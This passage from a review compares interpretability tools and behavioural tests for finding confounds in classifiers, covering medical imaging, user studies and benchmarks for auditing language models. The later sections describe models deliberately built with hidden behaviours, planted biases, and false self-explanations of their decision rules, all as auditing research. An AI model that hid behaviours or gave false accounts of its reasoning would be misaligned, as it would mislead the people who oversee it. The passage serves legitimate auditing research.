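M-TSI = largest fall in confidence from a patch outside the box / largest fall from a patch inside it.

If the most important patch in the background lowers the confidence by 0.12 and the most important one on the object lowers it by 0.08, the score is 1.5. A score above 1 suggests that the network depends more on something outside the object. The other score uses averages instead of maximums.

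Kang and colleagues applied this to three versions of the same transformer, each trained differently, using nearly 39,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. On photographs that all three classified correctly, the average score was 0.35 for the version trained with DINO, 0.64 for the one trained on labels and 0.68 for the third. By following up high scores, the researchers found photographs in which a watermark mattered more than the object.

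The researchers still had to look at several hundred photographs to find out what the high scores meant. The scores often had causes other than a confound. Space bars, hockey pucks and ping-pong balls had the highest average scores among correctly classified photographs, but these objects can be so small that they fill only one patch. In other cases, the box covered only part of the object, or two classes were almost the same. Some scores reflected shortcuts, as when a network identified a sport's equipment from the people playing.

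The researchers also applied the method to networks that detect breast masses on mammograms. In some images, the networks gave weight to fatty tissue in the chest, outside the breast. This is a useful lead, but the box can't distinguish a technical confound from real information about the patient. It would also miss a confound inside the breast, or a site signature that fills the whole image and remains when any one patch is removed. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the scores against known confounds.

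The method requires a particular type of network, but it measures only changes in the output, not the network's activations. In that respect, it is closer to a partial-input test than to a probe.

### Locating a shortcut that people can't see

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* presents OSCAR, a method that compares rankings of image regions. OSCAR starts from a named attribute, such as sex, and searches for the part of the image that reveals it.

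The method first removes from the suspect network's ranking of regions whatever it shares with the ranking from a network trained on balanced data. It does the same for the network that predicts sex, then correlates what remains of the two rankings. A high correlation means that the suspect network differs from the balanced one by favouring the regions that reveal sex. Multiplying the two remainders region by region produces a map of the regions that contribute most to the correlation.

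*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* tested this on networks that detect fluid around the lungs. In the training data, sex predicted the label for all but 50 of 10,000 X-rays. The correlation was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network's design and how the researchers divided the images. As they increased the share of training X-rays that broke the pattern to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero.

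For one network design, a probe recovered sex from the activations almost equally well in the most confounded network (AUC 0.924) and the balanced one (0.909). Yet the confounded network did much worse on patients who did not fit the pattern.

The researchers also used the maps to repair models by reducing the weight of the regions associated with the shortcut. In a face classifier that had learned to link blond hair with women, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. Shuffled maps left it at about 21%, so the location of the regions mattered. The repair did much less for chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one design and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for another, perhaps because signs of sex are spread over the whole image and fluid can appear in different places.

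### Which methods need labels for the confound

The methods differ in how much of the answer someone has to supply in advance.

| Method | Labels for the confound | Who or what judges the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | None | A person who looks at the groups of images |
| Reveal2Revise | None to find it, some images with and without it for the repair | A person, ideally with medical knowledge |
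| Sparse feature circuits | None to find it, balanced data to measure the repair | A person who reads the features |
| Chest-drain experiment | None to rate features, but needed for the balanced pool and the validation set | A language model |
| ICON | Yes, for every concept on the list | Whoever writes the list, followed by further tests |
| Attention-head search | None | A person who looks at the patches |
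| Patch removal | None, but someone must outline the object | A person who looks at high-scoring images |
| OSCAR | Yes, for the suspected attribute | A statistical test |

Correcting a confound often requires labels even when finding it does not. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a shortcut under conditions chosen to be difficult but common: little data, a confound that almost always agreed with the label, and a validation set with the same problem as the training set.

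Four of the five methods require group labels, which record an image's class and whether the image contains the confound. Group DRO trains the network to do well on the group where it performs worst, and deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. The other two use a direction in the activations, much like Reveal2Revise. One penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction, and the other removes it from the activations.

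Delzer and Bender ran these four methods twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels obtained from SpRAy. They know of no other widely suitable way to get such labels short of annotating images by hand. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or when one group was very small. If the confound and the label disagree in only 10 of 1,000 training images, for example, SpRAy has to place those 10 maps in their own group, and a person has to notice that group.

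The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't need group labels. It generates altered images that would change the network's answer and adds them to the training data. It improved performance on new data more consistently than the other four methods. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. But the altered images also need correct labels, so a person or a program must judge whether each alteration changed the signs of disease or only the confound.

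Choosing between repaired models was also unreliable. If the confound and the label disagree in 1% of images, a validation set of 200 contains about two such images. A model's accuracy on those two can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single image can determine which model a developer selects.

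## Whether people notice confounds when shown explanations

Many searches for unknown confounds end with a person looking at images or features and deciding whether something is wrong. A heat map can only prevent harm if the person looking at it recognises the problem and acts on it. Some medical writers assume that this will happen. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* discusses networks that use photographs of the face or neck to predict whether a patient's airway will be difficult to manage. It states that if such a network had learned to use background texture or compression artifacts, Grad-CAM would reveal this before the network was used on patients, while the AUC never would.

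### Rating models with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues measured how explanations differ between confounded and normal networks, and also tested whether 200 people noticed confounds when shown explanations. About half of these people had trained a machine-learning model before. All the participants assessed networks that recognise dog breeds, so they didn't need medical knowledge.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one of them about possible confounds. Participants saw the network's predictions, either alone or with saliency maps (SmoothGrad), concept scores or influence rankings. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

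| Shown to participants | Unwarned, normal network | Unwarned, confounded network | Warned, normal network | Warned, confounded network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for unwarned participants, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Even among warned participants, only those shown concept scores rejected the confounded network. Concept scores may have helped because they include the confound's name, whereas viewers have to interpret a saliency map.

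The results can also be read more favourably, because all three types of explanation significantly lowered unwarned participants' ratings of confounded networks, from 4 to 3. With saliency maps and concept scores, participants still rated the normal network 4, so these explanations seem to have alerted them that something was wrong with the confounded one. A cautious organisation might investigate a model that its reviewers rated 3 instead of 4.

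This reading doesn't fit influence rankings, which lowered the rating of the normal network just as much and so seem to have made people more sceptical of any network. The ratings also don't show whether a participant spotted the confound or merely found the explanation puzzling. One-point differences between medians may not mean much, since warned participants who saw only predictions preferred the confounded network to the normal one.

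In the study, explanations made unwarned people somewhat less confident in a confounded model, but not enough for them to reject it. Warning people without showing them explanations didn't help either, because they still gave the confounded model a 4.

### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians read about the symptoms, physical examination and laboratory results, and looked at a chest X-ray. They then made three assessments, judging whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each responsible.

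The clinicians saw two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

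About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that most influenced each prediction. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so its maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Age is a property of the patient, not a technical confound, but the clinicians faced the same task of noticing that the model was using the wrong part of the image.

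Without help, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The predictions changed their accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Each clinician made nine assessments with biased predictions, so an 11.3-point drop in accuracy is about one additional error per clinician. Heat maps reduced the drop by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This is consistent with a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point reduction would not have restored the clinicians' original accuracy.

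The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that the clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. Jabbour told the publication that the maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease, which the team had meant to be obvious. The team had expected clinicians to notice and disregard the predictions.

Many of them, like Adebayo and colleagues' unwarned participants, had little reason to be suspicious. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* that two-thirds did not know AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. More education might help, but *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a recent study in which AI literacy training did not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, among people making diagnoses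 with a language model.

The experiment measured how accurately clinicians diagnosed patients and did not test whether they could tell that the model was flawed. Some may have found a map odd but trusted the prediction anyway. They also saw only three biased cases, which gave them few chances to notice a pattern, and they were not imaging specialists, who might have understood the maps better.

### When specialists distrust a heat map

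Radiologists notice when a saliency map highlights the wrong place. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed saliency maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that some highlights were vague and some were in irrelevant places. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment showed that an odd map doesn't prove a model is confounded, so a radiologist who rejects every model with an odd map will reject some good ones.

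*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which readers may have rejected a correct prediction because its explanation looked wrong. Eight readers had judged a lesion benign. Two weeks later, they saw it again with a heat map and the model's correct prediction that it was malignant. Seven of the eight thought the map focused on the wrong region, and seven kept their wrong diagnosis. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the case to illustrate disagreements and the readers may have just preferred their first opinion. However, *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites controlled studies of systems that offer a second opinion, in which people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

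An irrelevant map can also mislead people about what a model will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested how well 1,150 online participants learned to predict a classifier's answers. Participants who saw maps that highlighted visually striking parts of the image, but contained no information about the classifier, did worse than those who saw no explanation.

### Two experiments from 2026

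People may notice that a model uses an irrelevant feature and not mind. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 participants to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The researchers explained each decision with five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way.

If all five explanation images showed a person at the same distance from the tracks as in the original image, the AI had presumably used distance. If they also had the same background, it had presumably used the background too, which was irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that explanation images could be too similar to the original, which would raise doubts about whether the AI could handle new images.

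Participants rated the AI 60.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the distance stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. The average was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only five of the 59 people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones and 40 had no clear preference. When the distance varied, which suggested that the AI was ignoring it, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They were therefore most favourable to the background, an irrelevant feature, when the AI seemed to be using it instead of the distance, the most relevant one.

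Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged whether the images matched in the ways that matter for danger, which is an easier question than what the AI had learned, and ignored the background because it doesn't matter for danger. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which concept-based explanations did help people recognise that a model relied on watermarks or backgrounds. Those explanations typically isolated the feature in a small patch, whereas here participants had to infer it from its repetition across five full scenes. A site signature would be even harder to notice, because it may be a slight difference in colour or texture.

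In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether accurate but irrelevant information could hide a shortcut. They built a model that supposedly predicted who would pass the US bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass.

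The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus short profiles of similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two, and trusted it more than the first group did.

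In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody in any group fully worked out what the model used. The researchers had deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed this. They also showed participants whether similar candidates had actually passed, not what the model predicted for them. The experiment is therefore a warning about uninformative explanations, but it doesn't show that people would overlook race and gender at the top of a feature ranking.

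Explanations that address bias directly may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that such explanations led to fairer parole decisions. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations to control the size and direction of the bias. With a real model, someone would have to find the bias before an explanation could describe it.

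### What the participants could not do

In the experiments by Adebayo, Jabbour, Correll, Müller and their colleagues, participants judged a model only from what the researchers showed them. They couldn't paste a tag on another image, remove a background or change a candidate's race to see whether the prediction changed. DeGrave and colleagues, by contrast, followed up their saliency maps by swapping the laterality markers between two X-rays. The user studies show that people often fail to reach the right conclusion from an explanation alone, but they don't show whether explanations help an investigator choose a better experiment.

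To test whether explanations help developers notice confounds, researchers could give two groups the same confounded model and the same tools for editing inputs, but show explanations to only one group. If the group shown explanations found the confound more often or with fewer edits, the explanations would have been useful even if nobody could interpret them with confidence.

The participants also had little time and usually no responsibility for the model. A developer might spend weeks on a model and know how each hospital collected its images. But expertise in machine learning may not be enough. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that saliency maps helped people familiar with the field choose between models, but its sample was too small to detect a slight improvement.

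Most of the evidence concerns images, and much of it saliency maps. Researchers have tested concept scores and influence rankings on people much less often, and none of the studies described here showed people SAE features. It is also unclear how closely participants look at explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment whose designers expected participants to study the explanations and judge whether they revealed a bias, which proved too optimistic. *Two4Two* (2021) cites earlier studies in which people trying to understand a model relied mostly on its predictions, even when they also had explanations.

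### Language models as readers of explanations

A language model can examine far more explanations than a person can, and Goodfire has used one to rate SAE features as possible shortcuts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about a model's internals helps another language model predict what the first one will do.

The researchers collected unexpected answers from language models, mostly to real users' prompts, and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function with parameters named "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

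Claude Opus 4.8 then received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also make up to five queries about the first model's activations. One tool listed the active SAE features with a description of each, and two others described the activations in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved on the estimates made without them, for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro replaced Claude Opus 4.8.

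The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never linked them, so readers could see what information the model encoded but had to guess which of it the model relied on. For one of the tools, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

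The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments on models trained to hide a secret or an unusual habit. Karvonen and colleagues think those cases were easier because the activations contained something that wasn't in the prompt. A hospital tag is more like the parameter names, because it is already in the input and only its effect is hidden. However, the reader in this experiment could see the whole prompt and often guess the cause from it, so internal tools might add more when the confound is hard for the reader to perceive, such as a scanner's texture.

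Even a tool that produces useful clues may not help an AI agent that uses it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not improve the agent's results. The agent sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate useful clues from noise, or didn't turn the clues into a hypothesis. The hidden behaviours were not technical confounds, and a more capable agent might do better.

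Language models have had more success when they could compare many explanations. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) first isolated the parts of recordings that explained a classifier's decisions. Several audio-language models described these parts, and another language model listed the recurring concepts. On data in which the researchers controlled whether a confound was present, the method reliably uncovered learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to recognise applause. A person still has to decide which of the listed concepts are confounds.

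## Direct comparisons of internal analysis and behavioral tests

A study that tests only saliency maps, or only edited inputs, can't show which of the two is the better use of an auditor's time. A fair comparison gives two auditors the same model and the same record of its answers, and also gives one of them information from inside the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 720 language models with known decision rules.

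### The Pando benchmark

The researchers fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten fields. In one of three scenarios, the model decides whether to buy a car based on its description, which includes brand, colour, condition and price. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of the fields. For example, it might say yes only to used cars under $30,000. The auditor has to work out which fields drive the answers, much as a hospital might want to know whether a classifier uses the lungs or the tag.

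Each auditor consists of two other language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten randomly chosen descriptions with the test model's answers, and sometimes also the output of one interpretability method on those descriptions. It guesses the rule, and GPT-4.1 uses that guess to predict the test model's answers to 90 other descriptions.

An interpretability tool can look useful only because nobody asked the model for its reasons. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to explain their true rule and a third to cite fields unrelated to it. They did not train the rest to give explanations.

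### A limit on what internal access can add

Let D be the record of queries and answers, V the model's own explanation, W the output of an interpretability method, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Write Acc* for the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets. Zhong and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

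The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The left side holds because an ideal predictor can ignore extra information, so having it can't lower accuracy. The right side limits how much accuracy can rise. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and a fair coin flip carries about 0.69 nats of uncertainty. If the tool removes 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the answers already reveal, it can't raise the best possible accuracy.

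Unlike an ideal predictor, a real auditor may make poor use of the record, in which case a tool can help without adding any information. Even a tool that does add information can distract the auditor.

### Gradients helped, and most other tools did not

The researchers tested the ordinary input gradient and RelP, a form of relevance propagation. They also tested SAE features, circuit tracing (which maps how internal features influence one another and the answer) and the logit lens (which translates the activations at each layer into the words they make most likely). The table gives the accuracy of the auditors' predictions, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

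| What the auditor gets besides the ten answers | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Input gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
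| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true, and was slightly worse than not asking when the model had learned to give false ones. Most medical image classifiers can't produce verbal explanations, so the first column of results is the closest match for them. In that column, RelP improved on the answers alone by 4.7 points, while SAE features and circuit tracing brought no reliable benefit.

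RelP helped more with naming the fields in the rule. Zhong and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the auditor named. An auditor who names two of a rule's three fields and nothing else scores 80%. For models without explanations, RelP raised the average score by 16.8 points, from 61.6% with the answers alone to 78.4%. This measure is probably more relevant to finding a confound, because knowing that a model uses the price is more urgent than knowing its exact cutoff.

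The other tools mostly showed what the model encoded. The researchers checked whether each tool's score for a field depended on which field it was or on whether the rule used it. With the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation in scores, and its role in the rule added only 2%. With RelP, the figures were 3% and 56%. Many SAE features had labels such as "car brands and models" and activated whenever a description mentioned a car, whether or not the brand affected the answer.

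The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they were made for the original Gemma model and might lack features for a newly learned rule. Mixing general text into the training data, which should keep the activations closer to the original model's, did not improve their results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that in earlier work SAEs showed promise with simple spurious features but often failed on data unlike their own training data.

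Better reasoning about the same ten answers can replace some of the internal access. Zhong and colleagues also tested a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers, and takes a vote among the rest. The program relies on the rule being a tree but uses no information from inside the model. For models without explanations, it reached 77.1% accuracy, closing a little under half of RelP's lead, and an F1 score of 68.0% for naming fields, closing over a third. For models with false explanations, its accuracy was 78.5%, almost the same as RelP's.

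### Why more queries shrink the advantage

With three answers instead of ten, RelP's lead over the answers alone was about 10 points for models without explanations or with false ones. The lead narrowed as the number of answers grew. The bound implies that it must eventually narrow, because a tool can't remove more uncertainty than remains after the recorded answers are taken into account.

Suppose the model uses only one of ten fields, and each field independently takes one of two equally common values. There are 20 possible rules, because either value of any field could mean yes. The first answer rules out the reverse of the true rule. Each of the 18 rules about other fields matches the model's answers on half of all descriptions, so about 18 / 8 ≈ 2 of them remain after three answers, and a tool that identifies the right field is very useful at that point. After ten answers, only 18 /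 1,024 ≈ 0.02 of them remain on average, so the tool adds almost nothing.

Confounds in real data are correlated with the intended signal. If a hospital tag and the disease agree on 99% of scans, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of ten random scans could distinguish a model that reads the tag from one that reads the lungs. Adding more random scans would help very slowly, so internal analysis might keep its advantage over many more queries than it does in Pando. But a tester who can paste one hospital's tag over another's can create a scan where the tag and disease disagree instead of waiting for one.

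Pando's auditors received random queries and couldn't choose their own. Yet the researchers used a behavioral test to establish which fields each model relied on. They replaced a field's value 10,000 times while holding the other nine fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time. This recovered the fields in the planted rules. Pando therefore compares internal tools with a short record of outputs, which is a much weaker baseline than a well-designed set of input edits.

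The models are also small, with two billion parameters, and the rules are synthetic. Every candidate is a labelled field in plain text, so neither method has to discover something like a scanner's texture. Zhong and colleagues consider this a favourable setting and treat failure in it as a warning about harder ones. They also had an AI agent work for about 25 hours on improving the auditor. After 78 attempts, the agent's best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP, and the agent had found no new kind of internal signal.

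### Results depend on how researchers train the test models

Pando's models learned their rules through extra training on a finished model, which may leave traces that an ordinary shortcut would not. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 language models, each with about one billion parameters and one of three odd habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training so that the habit appeared about equally often in every version.

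The versions behaved alike, but some were easier to interpret than others. The researchers also trained new models to imitate the original models' outputs, again matching how often the habit appeared. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the imitators.

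There is no simple way to correct for this, because the ranking of the training methods changed from one habit to another and sometimes between base models. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the one family where the researchers tried it, so chance is probably not the main cause. Habits were fairly consistently harder to detect when the researchers worked them into the model's normal training than when they added them afterwards. Real shortcuts also arise during normal training, so tests on models with habits added afterwards may overstate how well interpretability tools work.

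Training can also distort results in the other direction. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of Pando's models and found that learning the rules had damaged their general abilities, with chat quality at 85.7% of the original model's. Teaching the same rules with a gentler method, in which the model learns to prefer one answer over another, restored most of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage to the models may partly explain Pando's poor result for the logit lens.

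Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical question-answering models, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They gave an AI auditor ten of a model's biased answers and let it question the model further. Each of three internal tools helped the auditor describe biases about race, but one of them made its descriptions of biases about age worse. Without internal tools, the auditor did best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Race and age aren't technical confounds, but the experiment shows that a tool's usefulness can depend on the bias.

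Sheshadri and colleagues found the same dependence on training method in AuditBench, their collection of models with hidden behaviours. Internal tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but made almost no difference on models that had learned it from sample conversations. The best tools that used only prompts and answers outperformed the internal tools even where the internal tools helped most.

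These findings also limit what the experiments with planted tags and watermarks can establish. Adebayo and colleagues called a network confounded if adding a tag usually changed its answer. Two networks could meet that criterion equally well and still differ in how clearly their explanations reveal the tag. The problem may be smaller for the image networks, because they learned the tag and the task together, as a network would with a real confound. Szablewski and colleagues studied only language models, and the size of the effect in image networks is unknown.

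### Heat maps against confidence at new hospitals

Using real data from several hospitals avoids the problem of artificial test models, but then nobody knows for certain what the model has learned. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) therefore compared how well two signals identify wrong answers. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on other NIH X-rays and on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

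The internal signal was how strongly a saliency map focused on the chest. The researchers divided the chest's share of the total importance by its share of the image, much as Clark and colleagues had done for watermarks. A network that relied on a tag in the corner should get a low score. The behavioral signal was the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the cutoff for reporting a finding. For one of the networks, DenseNet-121, these are the AUCs for telling correct findings from wrong ones:

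| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Confidence was a modest predictor of errors, but it outperformed the saliency map at every site. The researchers then built a combined error detector at the NIH and applied it at the other hospitals. Adding the saliency score to the detector improved its AUC by no more than about 0.01 for either network, and in Hanoi it made DenseNet-121's detector worse. Maps that focused on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the different mix of diseases at each hospital.

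This experiment tested for errors, which can have many causes besides a confound. More than 97% of DenseNet-121's reported findings, including most of the wrong ones, had maps that focused on the chest more than an evenly spread map would. A model using a shortcut inside the chest, such as a drain, would also produce a map focused there. Confidence can miss a confound too, because a model that relies on a tag can be very confident, and low confidence doesn't show why an error occurred.

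### Naming a confound from outputs alone

Internal analysis used to have a clear advantage in suggesting which confounds to test, but some newer methods propose candidates without looking inside the model. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK does this for text by having a language model read the training examples. Researchers can also use the patterns it confirms in place of human labels when they retrain a classifier. On toxic comments, a classifier retrained this way reached 70.1% accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, the same as with human labels.

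For images, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, use only a classifier's output probabilities. The method searches for a description of whatever the classifier responds to:

1. An image generator draws a picture from a short description, such as "a picture of a bird".
2. The classifier gives the picture a probability for the class under study.
3. One language model looks at whether the probability rose or fell and suggests a change, and another rewrites the description.
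4. The process repeats up to 1,000 times. The method also tests single words from the best descriptions and keeps the ones that score highest.

The researchers tried this on Waterbirds, a collection of birds on artificial backgrounds in which most water birds appear over water. They had another model describe the high-scoring pictures. Common descriptions included "water" for water birds and "branch" for land birds, which matches the known confound. They used these words to sort the training photographs into groups and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, compared with 90.5% for a similar method that uses the model's weights and 89.9% for retraining with the true group labels. Retraining required the original photographs, so only the search for names worked from outputs alone.

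An image generator will often draw a duck on a pond without any influence from the classifier, so the search might return "water" even for a classifier that doesn't use backgrounds. Running the search on a classifier trained with balanced backgrounds would be a good test for such false alarms.

UNBOX is least suited to confounds that are hard to put into words. Carnemolla and colleagues report that it can fail when a classifier depends on fine texture or colour, as with pictures of howler monkeys in dense foliage. Site signatures in X-rays and tissue slides are often this kind of confound. The search is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics cards, so 1,000 steps for one class take over four hours.

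Image generators can also help test for a confound once someone has named it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a generator that makes an X-ray look as if it was taken from a different direction. Testers can then count how often a model's diagnosis changes, without needing unbiased data from elsewhere. Training on the altered images lowered this rate from 0.593 to 0.115 in the most biased setting. However, the generator can change only recorded variables, and the method assumes there are no hidden confounders.

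### The two approaches on common criteria

| | Internal analysis | Behavioral tests |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Weights, activations or gradients | Outputs only |
| Data and metadata | Attribution and SAEs work on ordinary cases. Probes need a record of the confound, and concept scores need examples of it | Subgroup tests need a record of the confound. External tests need labelled cases from another source. Edits need a way to change the confound |
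| Naming the confound | Can suggest candidates, but someone has to recognise them | External tests don't name it, and edits need a name first. UNMASK and UNBOX suggest names |
| Measuring its effect | Indirect, unless the analyst changes the activations | Edits measure it directly. External tests mix it with other differences between sites |
| Confounds people can't see | Probes can detect recorded ones. Saliency maps may highlight them without making them recognisable | External and subgroup tests can detect them, but they are hard to edit |
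| False alarms | Common with saliency maps, and with probes if the analyst treats encoding as reliance | Possible if an edit looks unnatural, or if sites differ in their patients or labels |
| Confounds shared by all sites | Can reveal them, because the model still uses them | External tests miss them. Edits and subgroup tests can find them once someone suspects them |
| Main cost | Expert time to interpret the results | Outside data, realistic edits or many queries |

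The work required depends on the case. A saliency map takes little computation, but *RoentMod* (2025) points out that experts must review large sets of maps to find a shortcut. An external test also takes little computation, but it may require a second hospital to share and label its scans. Training a new classifier on partial inputs needs no outside data, but *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) notes that the classifier's score gives only a lower bound on the available information, so a low score doesn't prove that the remaining input is free of confounds.

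False-alarm rates are hard to compare because few studies report them. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports them for a method that estimates how much a classifier relies on an image and how much on the accompanying text. Planting a hospital token in chest X-rays shifted the classifier from relying mainly on the text to relying mainly on the image. The method flagged every image with a planted shortcut and no normal cases at a strict threshold, but wrongly flagged 6.7% of the normal X-ray cases at a looser one. The test groups contained only about ten X-ray cases each, so even the strict threshold could have a false-alarm rate of several percent.

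### What raised the suspicion and what confirmed it

Most of the case reports used more than one method, so they provide another kind of comparison. The next table lists what first pointed to each suspected shortcut and what, if anything, confirmed it.

| Case | Raised or narrowed the suspicion | Confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | External test | Cohorts that differed only in how disease rates varied by hospital |
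| Hip fractures | Activations that predicted the scanner | Test set matched on patient and hospital variables |
| Surgical ink on skin | Knowledge of clinical practice | Photographs of the same moles with and without ink |
| Skin around a lesion | Partial-input test | Not confirmed for ordinary networks |
| COVID-19 on chest X-rays | Knowledge of the data sources and an external test, then saliency maps | Swapping the laterality markers |
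| Alzheimer's disease on brain scans | Knowledge of the preprocessing, then relevance maps | Not confirmed |
| Tumour biomarkers on slides | Subgroup tests | Subgroup tests |
| Cancer microbiome | Feature weights | Raw counts, and new classifiers trained on the tags alone |
| Enzyme bias in maps of open DNA | Attribution and motif discovery | Inserting motifs into random DNA |
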